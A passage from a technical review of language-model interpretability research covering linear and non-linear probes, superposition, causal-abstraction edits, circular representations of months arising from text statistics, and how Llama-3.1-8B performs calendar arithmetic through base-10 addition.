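| Llama-3.1-8B, capital | 6% | 40% | 27 points |
| Mistral-7B Instruct, capital | 6% | 12% | 11 points |

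The last column is a check for probes that score well by guessing common answers. For the colour of an object, the network probe scored 82% to 88% in all six models, but a network probe trained on shuffled answers did as well or better, because ten guesses cover most of the common colours.

Nadaf describes the five successes as information that the models encode non-linearly. The experiment doesn't establish this, because none of its readouts was a linear probe trained on the task's answers. The logit lens isn't trained, and the tuned lens learned only to rescale and shift each coordinate so that the activation resembled the final layer. Only the neural network learned from the answers. An ordinary linear classifier trained on them might have done just as well, and it would be surprising if one couldn't read a word's first letter.

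The five failures are weak evidence too. Each task has between 60 and 95 different inputs, a fifth of them used for testing. For a task such as synonyms, most of the correct test answers were probably words the network had never had to produce in training.

### What a real miss requires: non-linear superposition

So a convincing miss needs a feature that a good non-linear probe can read and that no linear probe can, whatever its training. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, turn this into a definition. Suppose a model writes its features linearly, as in the sum x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, and a decoder ψ estimates feature i from x. The quality of the estimate is

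Rᵢ² = 1 − E[(fᵢ − ψ(x)ᵢ)²] / Var(fᵢ).

A set of features is in superposition if each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other's and some decoder can read every feature i with an Rᵢ² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance. This is *linear superposition* if a linear decoder can reach that threshold, and *non-linear superposition* if only non-linear decoders can.

The earlier example from Shi and colleagues, in which Monday and rain push a single number in opposite directions, is non-linear superposition.

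Prieto and colleagues produced both linear and non-linear superposition in a small network that compressed 12 features into m dimensions and reconstructed them with a ReLU. The features were correlated as if they lay around a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged them in a circle and relied on linear superposition. Under more moderate compression, with six to ten dimensions, it put them in opposite pairs and needed the ReLU to separate them. With 12, each feature had its own direction.

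Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, favors the linear solution because its squared weights add up to only m, compared with roughly the number of features for the non-linear solution. Language models are usually trained with weight decay, so there is some reason to expect linear superposition in them when features are correlated.

No one seems to have clearly demonstrated non-linear superposition in a large language model. Othello-GPT's black and white discs and subject–verb agreement in Pythia don't qualify, because in both cases linear probes can read the simpler features that determine the answer. Lee and colleagues list circles and spirals among the known counterexamples in language models, but linear probes can read those if given a suitable target. The only magnitude-based code on their list is from a recurrent network.

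### Onion codes in small recurrent networks

That code is the "onion" representation that Csordás and colleagues found in small networks trained to repeat up to nine symbols, each one of 30 possible symbols. After the last symbol, the network's state is roughly

h = s₁e(a₁) + s₂e(a₂) + … + s₉e(a₉),

where e(a) is the vector for symbol a and the scales s₁, s₂, … get steadily smaller.

The scales come from the network's gates, which set how much of each new input enters the state. In the small networks, all the gates close gradually and together, so each symbol enters at a smaller scale than the one before. When the network starts to repeat the sequence, the first symbol dominates the state and determines the output. That output becomes the next input, which lets the network subtract the first symbol from the state, so that the second symbol dominates.

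If each symbol in each position counts as a separate feature, the state is approximately a linear sum of 270 feature vectors. But the vectors for the same symbol in different positions are parallel, so no linear readout can distinguish the positions. This fits Prieto and colleagues' definition of non-linear superposition.

Csordás and colleagues trained several probes on the state of a 64-dimensional network. A linear probe failed, and so did a small neural network that had to produce the entire sequence at once. A recurrent probe also failed if it didn't receive its own previous outputs. The probes that worked read one symbol, subtracted it from the state and then read the next, and one built specifically for this encoding was 98% accurate. In principle, a large enough neural network could learn to do these subtractions internally. But a researcher who had tried only a linear probe and a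 small neural network would have wrongly concluded that the state didn't contain the sequence.

Besides the two edits described earlier, swapping the subspace for a single position and adding a scaled difference between two symbols' vectors, they tried swapping the subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. These are the shares of edits that changed the output correctly:

| Dimensions | Single positions (linear) | Neighbouring pairs (linear) | Scaled difference (onion) |
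|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The 256-dimensional network had a linear code for pairs of symbols, but it would have looked non-linear to anyone who tested only single positions. Othello-GPT also had a linear code for a different set of features from the one first tested.

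The scaled edit worked at every network size, including in networks with a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code. The evidence that the smallest networks use one is that the scaled edit works in them while both linear edits fail.

An onion code also needs a decoder that can remove its layers one at a time. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same small size without feeding the outputs back in, probes that read everything at once could decode the state. The code suits reading a list in a fixed order, but not looking up an arbitrary item. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers, which also receive their own outputs when they generate text, but they didn't test this.

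### Bias probes: little room for improvement

The largest direct comparison on language models found no general advantage for non-linear probes. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, looked for information about gender, race, religion and age in four sizes of GPT-2, in BERT-base and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each probe had to tell two groups apart, such as men and women, from 300 sentences. Either 10%, 30% or 100% of the sentences named a group, and the rest were neutral and had random labels.

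Six models, four attributes and three proportions give 72 settings. Each probe's score is its AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random sentence from one group above a random sentence from the other, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe | Median AUC compared with the linear probe | Settings where it gained more than 0.005 | Settings where it detected a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | – | – | 69 of 72 |
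| RBF kernel | −0.068 | 0 of 72 | 46 of 72 |
| Small neural network | −0.015 | 4 of 72 | 53 of 72 |

The design left little for a non-linear probe to gain. When every sentence named a group, the linear probe already had an AUC of 1.000 for every model and attribute in a larger test with 680 sentences. When only a share α of the sentences do, even a perfect probe can't rank two neutral sentences. Two randomly chosen sentences are both neutral with probability (1 − α)², and the probe is then right half the time, so the best possible AUC is

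1 − (1 − α)²/2.

The highest score any probe could reach is 0.755 for α = 0.3 and 0.595 for α = 0.1. At α = 0.3, the linear probe scored between 0.67 and 0.73, so any other probe could improve on it by at most 0.08.

Hai and Li also prove that if the two groups form bell-shaped clusters of the same shape, with the neutral sentences centred halfway between them, the best linear probe is the best probe of any kind. The extra flexibility of a non-linear probe then only makes it easier to fit the random labels, which with α = 0.1 means 270 of the 300 labels.

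The four gains are consistent with this account. Three were on BERT-base, where the linear probe fell furthest below the theoretical maximum, and the largest was 0.035. Hai and Li recommend a non-linear probe only when the linear one falls measurably short of that maximum.

Their results on artificial data show that curvature alone doesn't give non-linear probes an advantage. They placed two groups of points at different positions on a sphere and added noise in every direction of the surrounding space. The kernel and the neural network did no better than the linear probe. Even a method that used the true sphere and measured distances along its surface scored 0.934, against 0.933 for the linear probe. A flat cut can separate two clusters on a sphere, and the noise also blurred positions along the surface. Under Hai and Li's theory, a method that follows the surface could do better if the noise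 moved points only along it.

### Viewpoint rotation: information that may not be there

A linear probe can also score badly because the model hasn't worked out the answer. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) introduces 19,591 text puzzles in which the viewpoint turns left or right two to five times, always by a multiple of 90°. The model has to say what is visible after the last turn.

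Linear probes on LLaMA2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-VL-7B predicted the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, which is unsurprising because both appear in the text. They were much less accurate on the resulting orientation. Yang and colleagues also tried non-linear probes, including small neural networks, and reached the same conclusions.

Orientation is cyclic, but a circular representation probably doesn't explain why the linear probes failed. Orientation has only four values here, and a linear classifier could read all four from a circle, just as it can read the seven days. A simpler explanation is that the models probably often failed to compute the orientation in the first place, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 49% of the puzzles and LLaMA2-7B-chat only 19%.

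### Why small networks may be a poor guide to large ones

Conditions for non-linear decoding were unusually good in the recurrent networks. Csordás and colleagues could generate as many labelled sequences as they wanted, and the state had to hold little besides the sequence. Both conditions help because the later symbols in an onion code are very small. If each scale were half the previous one, the ninth symbol would have 1/256 of the first symbol's length, and anything else in the state would have to be smaller still. A language model's activation also carries the topic, the grammar and much else, so such a code would be harder to maintain, and harder for a researcher to find with 300 sentences.

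Wider recurrent networks switched to linear subspaces, and large language models are far wider, but they also have far more features to represent. Csordás and colleagues argue that the type of representation depends on the number of features relative to the number of dimensions, and that by this measure a large model may need to compress its features as much as their smallest networks did.

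## What the success or failure of a probe proves

A linear probe's success does not by itself show that the model has learned to represent the property as a direction, though researchers often conclude that it has. They may also conclude too much from a failed probe, whose score alone does not show that the model lacks the property or stores it non-linearly.

### Why probes succeed on untrained networks

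*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studied a network that designs drug molecules. A linear probe on the trained network's activations predicted how drug-like a molecule is with a score of 0.586, compared with 0.581 on a copy of the network with random weights. Only the trained network can design good molecules, so training must have changed something important that the probe didn't detect.

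Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain how this can happen. Each neuron in a random network computes some arbitrary function ψ of the input t. Let z(t) be the quantity we want to read, such as the position of an object in a picture. If z varies smoothly enough, it equals a weighted average of *all* the functions a random neuron might compute,

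z(t) = E[β ψ(t)],

where each possible neuron has its own weight β. A network with d neurons contains a random sample of d such functions, so the linear readout

(1/d) × (β₁ψ₁(t) + β₂ψ₂(t) + … + β_dψ_d(t))

is a sample average. Like an opinion poll, it becomes more accurate as the sample grows. Its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where K limits the size of the functions and R is larger for quantities that vary more sharply. Training plays no part in this argument. The proof shows only that good weights exist, though, and a probe still has to find them from limited data.

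An obvious precaution is to compare the model with a randomised copy, but the result depends on which parts are randomised. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test on Pythia-160m in which linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places. When the model kept its trained embeddings but had random weights in every later layer, the probes still reached an R² of about 0.38 at the last layer. Some of the geographic information that probes find in a language model may therefore come directly from the words in the place names.

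### Three checks on a successful probe

A linear probe can score equally high on two different arrangements of activations. In the first, the activations lie close to a flat sheet whose directions are the quantities of interest. In the second, the sheet also bends through hundreds of other dimensions, and the quantities account for only a small share of the variation in the activations. Kutluozen and colleagues call the first arrangement a linear world model and propose three checks for it.

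*Reverse predictivity* turns the probe around and predicts the activation x from the quantities z:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖x − (Wz + b)‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²,

with W and b chosen to give the best fit. Suppose two quantities each have their own coordinate, and the activation has 98 other coordinates that vary just as much but are uncorrelated with them. The forward R² is 1, but the reverse R² is only 2/100, or 0.02. In general, r independent quantities can account for no more variance than the first r principal components do. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report what share of this ceiling the quantities reach.

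*Spectral concentration* measures how much of the variance in the first r principal components, after they are rescaled to equal variance, is a linear function of the quantities. *Transfer* means training the probe under one set of conditions and testing it under another.

They first tried the checks on small networks whose inputs were 256 random waves computed from two hidden numbers. They trained some of these networks to report the two numbers through a linear readout and left others random. These are the results at a width of 1,024:

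| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |

Weight decay matters because reading a number from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it tends to increase the share of the variance that the two numbers account for. The network without weight decay had learned the task just as well, so a lower reverse score doesn't mean that a network has learned less.

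At this width, only reverse predictivity still clearly separated the trained networks from the random one. Spectral concentration was close to 1 in both trained networks, but in the random network it had risen from 0.31 at a width of 64 to 0.71. The random network had also nearly caught up with the trained ones on transfer.

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested pretrained vision models on drawings of four people and two animals in two visual styles. For the image model DINOv3-B/16, a linear probe predicted the positions with an average R² of 0.88. With random weights, the average was 0.33, or 0.66 with a better-tuned probe. The positions explained a minority of the variance in the trained model's activations, with a reverse R² of 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the random model. When the probe was trained on one style and tested on the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions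 fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the random one. Training had evidently produced directions that still partly predict position when the style changes.

All six vision transformers tested had a higher reverse R² on these drawings than the same models with random weights. On photographs of faces, two of them reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling, against 7% to 11% with random weights. But on two standard sets of artificial images, the pretrained model had a higher forward score than the random one and a lower reverse score. The random network's activations varied along only a few directions on those images, so the labelled quantities easily explained a large share of that variance. Larger versions of DINOv3 also predicted positions more accurately, even though positions explained less of the variance in their activations. A model that represents many things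 will have a low reverse score for any one of them, so a low score is almost inevitable for a single concept in a large language model.

Kutluozen and colleagues also warn that a quantity stored faithfully along a curve scores low. On the idealised circle of weekdays, the day number predicts the activation with a reverse R² of only 0.33, even if the activation contains nothing but the day. The sine and cosine of the day's angle predict the activation perfectly, so the choice of target matters here too.

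### When a linear probe fails

*Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the usual view that negative results are "weak evidence of absence". A failed linear probe shows only that a linear readout doesn't work at the layer and token tested. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), for example, a linear probe predicted the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions with only 32% accuracy. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, reached 88%. The activations therefore did contain the answer, but the attention probe may have done better because it read more tokens rather than because it drew curved boundaries.

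When a more powerful probe succeeds, it may have learned the task itself. The attention probe above scored only 28% when trained on random labels, which suggests that it wasn't just memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this kind of test, using an early language model called ELMo. In its main example, probes labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a fixed random label, so "cat" might always count as a verb and "run" always as a preposition. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

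| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was hardly better than the linear probe at grammar but far better at memorising. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on, a neural network scored 92.3% and the simplest probe scored 89.0%. On the matching control, they scored 93.0% and 82.4%. The three-point gain on the second task could therefore easily come from memorising rather than from non-linear structure, though the control doesn't prove that it does.

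*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so the ideal probe for the control is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the activations come from a random model. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily the activations reveal which word is present, as well as on how powerful the probe is. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a complicated rule then requires more bits, even if its accuracy is high.

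A control also tests only for the shortcut it was designed to detect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes might have predicted success from how far into the model's reasoning an activation came. Assigning a random label to each word would not have detected this, so the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. The probes still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B.

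### The non-linear representation dilemma

Editing activations tests whether the model uses the information, so it may avoid these problems. But if a researcher learns a flexible map to make the edit, the edit may succeed because of what the map learned rather than how the model uses the information.

Causal abstraction uses such edits to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. For example, a good model continues "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". One possible algorithm stores in a single variable whether the first or the second person is giving, then picks the other name. To look for this variable, researchers learn an invertible function φ, the alignment map, which rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They run the model on two sentences, replace the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable in one with those from the other,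 and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. If the model's answers change as the algorithm's would, they conclude that the model implements the algorithm. When φ is a rotation, this is activation patching in a linear subspace. With a non-linear φ, researchers can also swap the position along a curve.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. Passing this test is then no evidence that the network uses a particular algorithm. The network must be large enough, give different inputs different activations at every layer, and have some activation at each layer that leads to each possible output. Because every input has its own activation, φ can work like a lookup table. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can send each combination of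 two inputs to an activation that produces the required answer.

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned. In experiments on the task with names, however, a learned non-linear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly even in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. In the 410-million-parameter model, it did so at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy. This creates a dilemma, because a linear map may miss a curved variable, but an unrestricted map can find any variable anywhere. The paper's advice is to use linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity.

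*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares the theorem to an old argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, claims about which computation a system implements become trivial. The paper replies that such claims are always relative to a class of mappings. It accepts a minimal definition of implementation that allows any mapping, but argues that not every such mapping explains the system's behaviour. A good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs. One of the non-linear maps failed to do this when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names absent from its training data.

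This reply allows curved representations but not arbitrary ones. The evidence for circles and helices in language models is also largely unaffected by the theorem, because the edits there used linear probes or fixed formulas with few adjustable parts rather than arbitrary maps.

Restricting φ to linear maps still doesn't rule out false findings. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to a language model. It has the value a = −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and a = +1 if it is feminine, but it has no outgoing connections and can't affect anything. Let b be a coordinate that the model does use, with low values leading to a singular verb and high values to a plural one. A simple linear map that links them is

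u = a, v = b − 3a.

Replacing u for "the man" with u for "the woman" while keeping v fixed raises b by 6, since b = v + 3u. That may be enough to change the verb from "is" to "are". The link between gender and verb exists only in the map, but the edit makes the model's verb appear to depend on gender.

In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear map located a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition, and swapping its value changed the tens digit as expected. But deleting the plane that contained the variable lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model may not depend much on the plane, but models can sometimes compensate for a deletion, so the result doesn't prove that the plane is unused. Deletion, which Gurnee and colleagues also tried on Claude's character counts, is therefore useful alongside swapping.

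### Which non-linear probes to allow

The low-degree polynomial probes of Lee and Kondor are a compromise between linear probes and unrestricted ones. Their argument that a model's coordinates are partly arbitrary rests on a symmetry in its last step, where a matrix Λ turns the final activation x into a score for every token. For any invertible matrix A,

(ΛA⁻¹)(Ax) = Λx,

so a model with activations Ax and readout ΛA⁻¹ behaves exactly like the original. Lee and Kondor also prove the converse. If two models with the same number of dimensions always give the same scores, and both make full use of those dimensions, then some matrix A must connect their final activations. A readout with a constant term also allows a constant shift. A family of probes should therefore survive any such change of coordinates.

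Quadratic functions pass this test, because

(ax + b)² = a²x² + 2abx + b²

is still quadratic. Sine waves don't, if the family is also to stay small. Stretching sin x gives sin 2x, sin 3x and so on, and no finite set of functions can produce all of them by weighted sums. The theorem described earlier rules out every small family except the polynomials up to a fixed degree.

The result depends on defining a "small" family as one that consists of weighted sums of finitely many fixed functions. This definition excludes small neural networks. Symmetry under a change of coordinates doesn't by itself favour polynomials over them, because a network's first layer can absorb the change.

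The symmetry helps to choose among polynomial probes. Lee and Kondor fitted quadratic probes to artificial data and then changed the coordinates at random 20 times. A full quadratic probe, rewritten for the new coordinates, gave the same predictions to within rounding error. A probe restricted to 50 products of the original coordinates failed, with an R² of −18.3, when it had to use the corresponding 50 products of the new coordinates. Probes that use products of a few linear readouts don't have this weakness.

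Researchers using the theory must still choose the probe's degree, and a full quadratic probe still needs a control task because it overfits easily. The symmetry is exact only at the last layer. Lee and Kondor suggest that middle layers, where researchers have found most of the circles and helices, may have weaker or only approximate symmetries, which might justify a richer family of probes.

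## Whether circles are used in computation or reflect the statistics of text

A language model may arrange the months in a circle because it uses the circle to calculate, or only because January is more closely associated with December and February than with July in its training text. Even a carefully controlled probe finds the same circle in both cases. GPT-2 has circles for days and months but can't do calendar arithmetic, which is a reason to doubt that calculation is the whole explanation.

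### How word counts produce a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle to how often pairs of words occur near each other. Their proofs concern word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector and do nothing further with it. Let P(i, j) be the probability that words i and j occur together within a short stretch of text, and P(i) the frequency of word i. Methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate

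M(i, j) = log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ).

This is zero if two words occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often.

The theory assumes that M for two months depends only on the interval between them, so it is the same for January and March as for June and August. Counts from Wikipedia fit this closely. If the months are numbered from 0 to 11 and c(m) is the value at an interval of m months, then c(m) = c(−m) = c(m + 12), because the year wraps around. Each row of the 12 × 12 table of these values is therefore the row above it shifted by one place, so the table is a circulant matrix.

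The eigenvectors of a matrix are the lists of numbers that it only rescales. For a circulant matrix like this one, they are waves. Multiplying the table by a wave with k peaks a year gives

Σⱼ c(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12), where λₖ = Σₘ c(m) cos(2πkm/12).

This follows from replacing j with i − m and expanding the cosine of the difference. The sin(2πkm/12) terms cancel because intervals m and −m have the same c but opposite sines. A sine wave is also multiplied by the same λₖ, so the waves come in pairs.

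The eigenvectors also supply the coordinates of the words. To make the dot products match the table, each month takes its entry in every eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of that eigenvector's λ. For k = 1, month i gets

√(λ₁/6) × (cos(2πi/12), sin(2πi/12)),

which puts the twelve months evenly around a circle. This pair has the largest λ because c is high for neighbouring months and low for opposite ones, much like a wave with one peak a year. PCA therefore finds the circle first. Nothing in the derivation involves calendar arithmetic.

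The remaining waves bend the circle into further dimensions. In Wikipedia, c falls roughly exponentially with the interval. If the fall is exactly exponential, the formula for λₖ implies that the flat circle holds at most 63% of the variance and that the second harmonic is always at least half as strong as the first. In three dimensions, the months lie on a saddle-shaped surface. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) found similar bending in Mistral 7B. The two-dimensional plots of days and months by Engels and colleagues had hidden it.

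### Years, places and linear probes

Years don't wrap around, so the first and last have neighbours on only one side. The table is no longer circulant, but Karkada and colleagues could still solve it exactly for an exponential fall. The coordinates are again sines and cosines, with frequencies that are no longer whole numbers. Let x run from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last. If the fall is slow, the first two coordinates are close to multiples of sin(πx/2) and cos(πx), apart from a constant shift. Since

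cos(πx) = 1 − 2 sin²(πx/2),

plotting one against the other gives a parabola, an arch with two loose ends. The higher waves add ripples like those in Claude's character counts.

The same waves explain why linear probes can recover dates and places so well. A weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. For a one-dimensional quantity, a probe that uses r components has a squared error roughly proportional to 1/r. The slow waves come first, so a few components are enough to put values in rough order, but recovering exact values takes many. Gurnee and Tegmark saw this pattern in their probes for places and dates.

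### Checking the predictions, and deleting the months

Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted shapes with word embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B. The months formed a circle in both, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed a rippled arch. The comparison relies mainly on plots. For the word embeddings, the theory correctly predicts the waves' frequencies and relative sizes, but usually not their absolute sizes.

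Some of the departures have obvious causes. In the word embeddings, "May" sits away from the circle because "may" is also a verb. In Gemma, the distortion fades when the prompt makes clear that the word is a month. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so much text about them. Gemma also receives years one digit at a time, so its representations of 1735 and 1835 are more similar than the theory predicts.

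To simulate text in which no passage names two months, the researchers set every month–month entry in the table of counts to the value expected by chance. This erased the numbers the derivation started from. Surprisingly, the months still lay in the right order around a circle in 1,000-dimensional embeddings of a 25,000-word vocabulary.

This happens because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. The time of year therefore affects a large part of the table, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions keep just the table's strongest patterns. Changing 144 of the table's 625 million entries barely affects those patterns. Ten well-chosen seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

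The proofs don't cover language models, and the researchers didn't retrain one on altered text, so for language models the evidence rests on resemblance. But the word embeddings show that text statistics are enough to produce a circle even when there are no later layers to use it, so finding a circle in a model is no evidence that the model calculates with it.

### What distance along the curve means

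If text statistics shape the curve, its distances should reflect how closely related the values are. Modell and colleagues work out when this holds exactly. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance d between them, such as the number of days between two dates. They rescale the activations to length 1 and assume that for nearby values z and z′

cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d(z, z′)²),

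where φ(z) is the activation for z and g is a smooth function that starts at 1 and decreases.

For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. A small step d in the concept therefore moves the activation by about √(−2g′(0)) × d. This factor is the same everywhere, so the length of any stretch of the curve is the factor times the corresponding distance in the concept. The straight-line distance between two far-apart points need not be proportional to their distance in the concept, because the curve may bend back on itself.

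They tested this on colours, dates and years. In GPT-2, ordering the years of the 20th century by distance along the curve from 1900 gave a rank correlation of over 0.99 with the true order. In a text-embedding model from OpenAI, colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, although the inputs were only text.

The two theories don't fit together perfectly. If similarity falls exponentially, then for small steps it drops in proportion to d rather than d², so g isn't smooth at zero. The curve's measured length would then grow without limit as it was sampled more finely. The conflict disappears if the model keeps only the slower waves, because those trace a smooth curve.

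### Circles from compression and circles for calculation

Preserving these statistics can also help a network represent words in limited space. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network on lists of which words, from a vocabulary of 10,000, appeared in passages of Wikipedia. The network had to compress each list into 1,000 numbers and then rebuild it. The months again formed a circle, with seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with.

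Overlap between features, which the usual account of superposition treats as noise, helps the network here. "Christmas" is more likely when "December" is present, and the overlap between their vectors adds to the network's estimate for "Christmas". If a passage names all twelve months, their contributions almost cancel. A linear decoder could recover the months with an R² of 0.98. When the network had more dimensions, the circle disappeared and the months' directions became orthogonal. Roman numerals also formed an ordered pattern, which persisted at widths where the circle of months had already disappeared.

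But correlations can't explain every circle. Circles also form in networks that learn modular addition, where each pair of numbers occurs only once, so no two numbers occur together more often than any others. Prieto and colleagues say that such networks have value-coding features, which store a quantity needed for the calculation, such as a sine or a coordinate. Presence-coding features only record that something, such as the word "March", is there.

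They checked this on modular addition and on a network that judges where one US city lies relative to another. In each case, they either kept only the directions for the stored quantities or removed only those directions.

| | Intact | Only those directions kept | Those directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 94% | 3% |
| Relative position of cities | 98% | 93% | 22% |

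One suggested test for whether a circle is used in computation or reflects the statistics of text is to check whether its pattern matches how often the items occur together. This test can't settle the matter for months in a language model. Months occur together in a cyclic pattern, so a circle should form whether or not the model also calculates with it. The only way to find out is to trace a calculation through the model.

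### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B, with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 + 8 = 14, as it would for an ordinary sum, and then converts 14 to February. A model that added on the circle of months would instead start at August and turn six steps of 30° to reach February. They also used questions about weekdays and 24-hour times, with durations of up to two full cycles, and plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

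They first looked for where the addition happens, using distributed alignment search, which is the causal abstraction test described earlier, restricted to linear subspaces. Swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", for example, should give December. For months, the best subspaces had eight dimensions.

At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month gave the predicted answer in 93% of tests, and swapping the duration did so in 98%. Immediately after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer itself now worked in 85% of tests. The same change happened at this point for weekdays, hours and sums. This shows where the model combines its two inputs, but it doesn't rule out that the MLP does this by rotating a circle.

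### Moving answers between sums and calendar questions

Swaps between different tasks provide stronger evidence. When the researchers patched the answer's subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". It converted these patched sums to months about as accurately as it answered ordinary questions. Its accuracy with patched sums was at least 40% on all three calendar tasks.

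They also patched in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model tended to answer 14 (8 + 6). Questions whose sums were 9 and 21 produced different numbers, which is hard to reconcile with addition on a circle of twelve months, where both are the same point, September. When the model had answered the calendar question wrongly, the patch still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. For "twenty months after October", the model could compute 30 but then fail to convert it to a month.

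Sometimes the patched sum was 100 too high, for example 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds for calendar questions because those questions never require them.

For weekdays, the numbers were consistently shifted by four, as if Monday were 5 rather than 1, and the steering experiment described below worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers chose this numbering to fit the results and have no good explanation for it, so the case for base-10 addition is stronger for months and hours.

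### The missing circle and the Fourier probes

If the model computed the answer by rotating around the circle of months, a circle for the answer should appear in layer 18, where the answer appears. But circular probes did not reliably find a circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25, although they found one in almost every layer at the token for the starting month.

On its own, this is weak evidence, because the probes used only the five directions of greatest variance. Layer 18 of Llama could contain a hidden circle, like the answer circle in Mistral 7B that Engels and colleagues needed regression to find.

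The researchers did, however, find other circles there. A Fourier probe is a circular probe with a chosen period T, here trained to predict

sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T),

where n is the sum. They trained these probes on plain sums, for every period up to 150. Periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 could be read clearly, and 50 and 100 fairly well, much as in the number helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark. The probes then revealed the same circles in the calendar questions, where n is the sum before conversion to a month, day or hour. For a sum of 14, the angle is 144° with period 10 and 288° with period 5, and both are the same as for 4. The longer periods separate 4 from 14. They can't separate 14 from 114, because 100 is a multiple of all six periods, and this may be why some patched sums came out 100 too high.

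Feucht and colleagues tested whether the model uses these features by steering with them. "Four months after March" has a sum of 7, so setting the angles to those for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, the target answers became much more likely in all four tasks. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and results varied a lot between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January." The Fourier features affect the answer, but later layers evidently rely on other information too.

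### Twenty-eight neurons

The same study also found neurons that do the adding. It identified 28 neurons in layer 18, or 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP, whose output lies largely in the subspace for the answer to plain sums. The neurons it selected separately for months, weekdays and hours were all among these 28, except for one selected for hours.

The researchers then switched off either the 28 neurons or all the others in the same MLP. For the calendar tasks, these are the results for durations of up to one cycle:

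| Task | Intact | Only the 28 left on | The 28 switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

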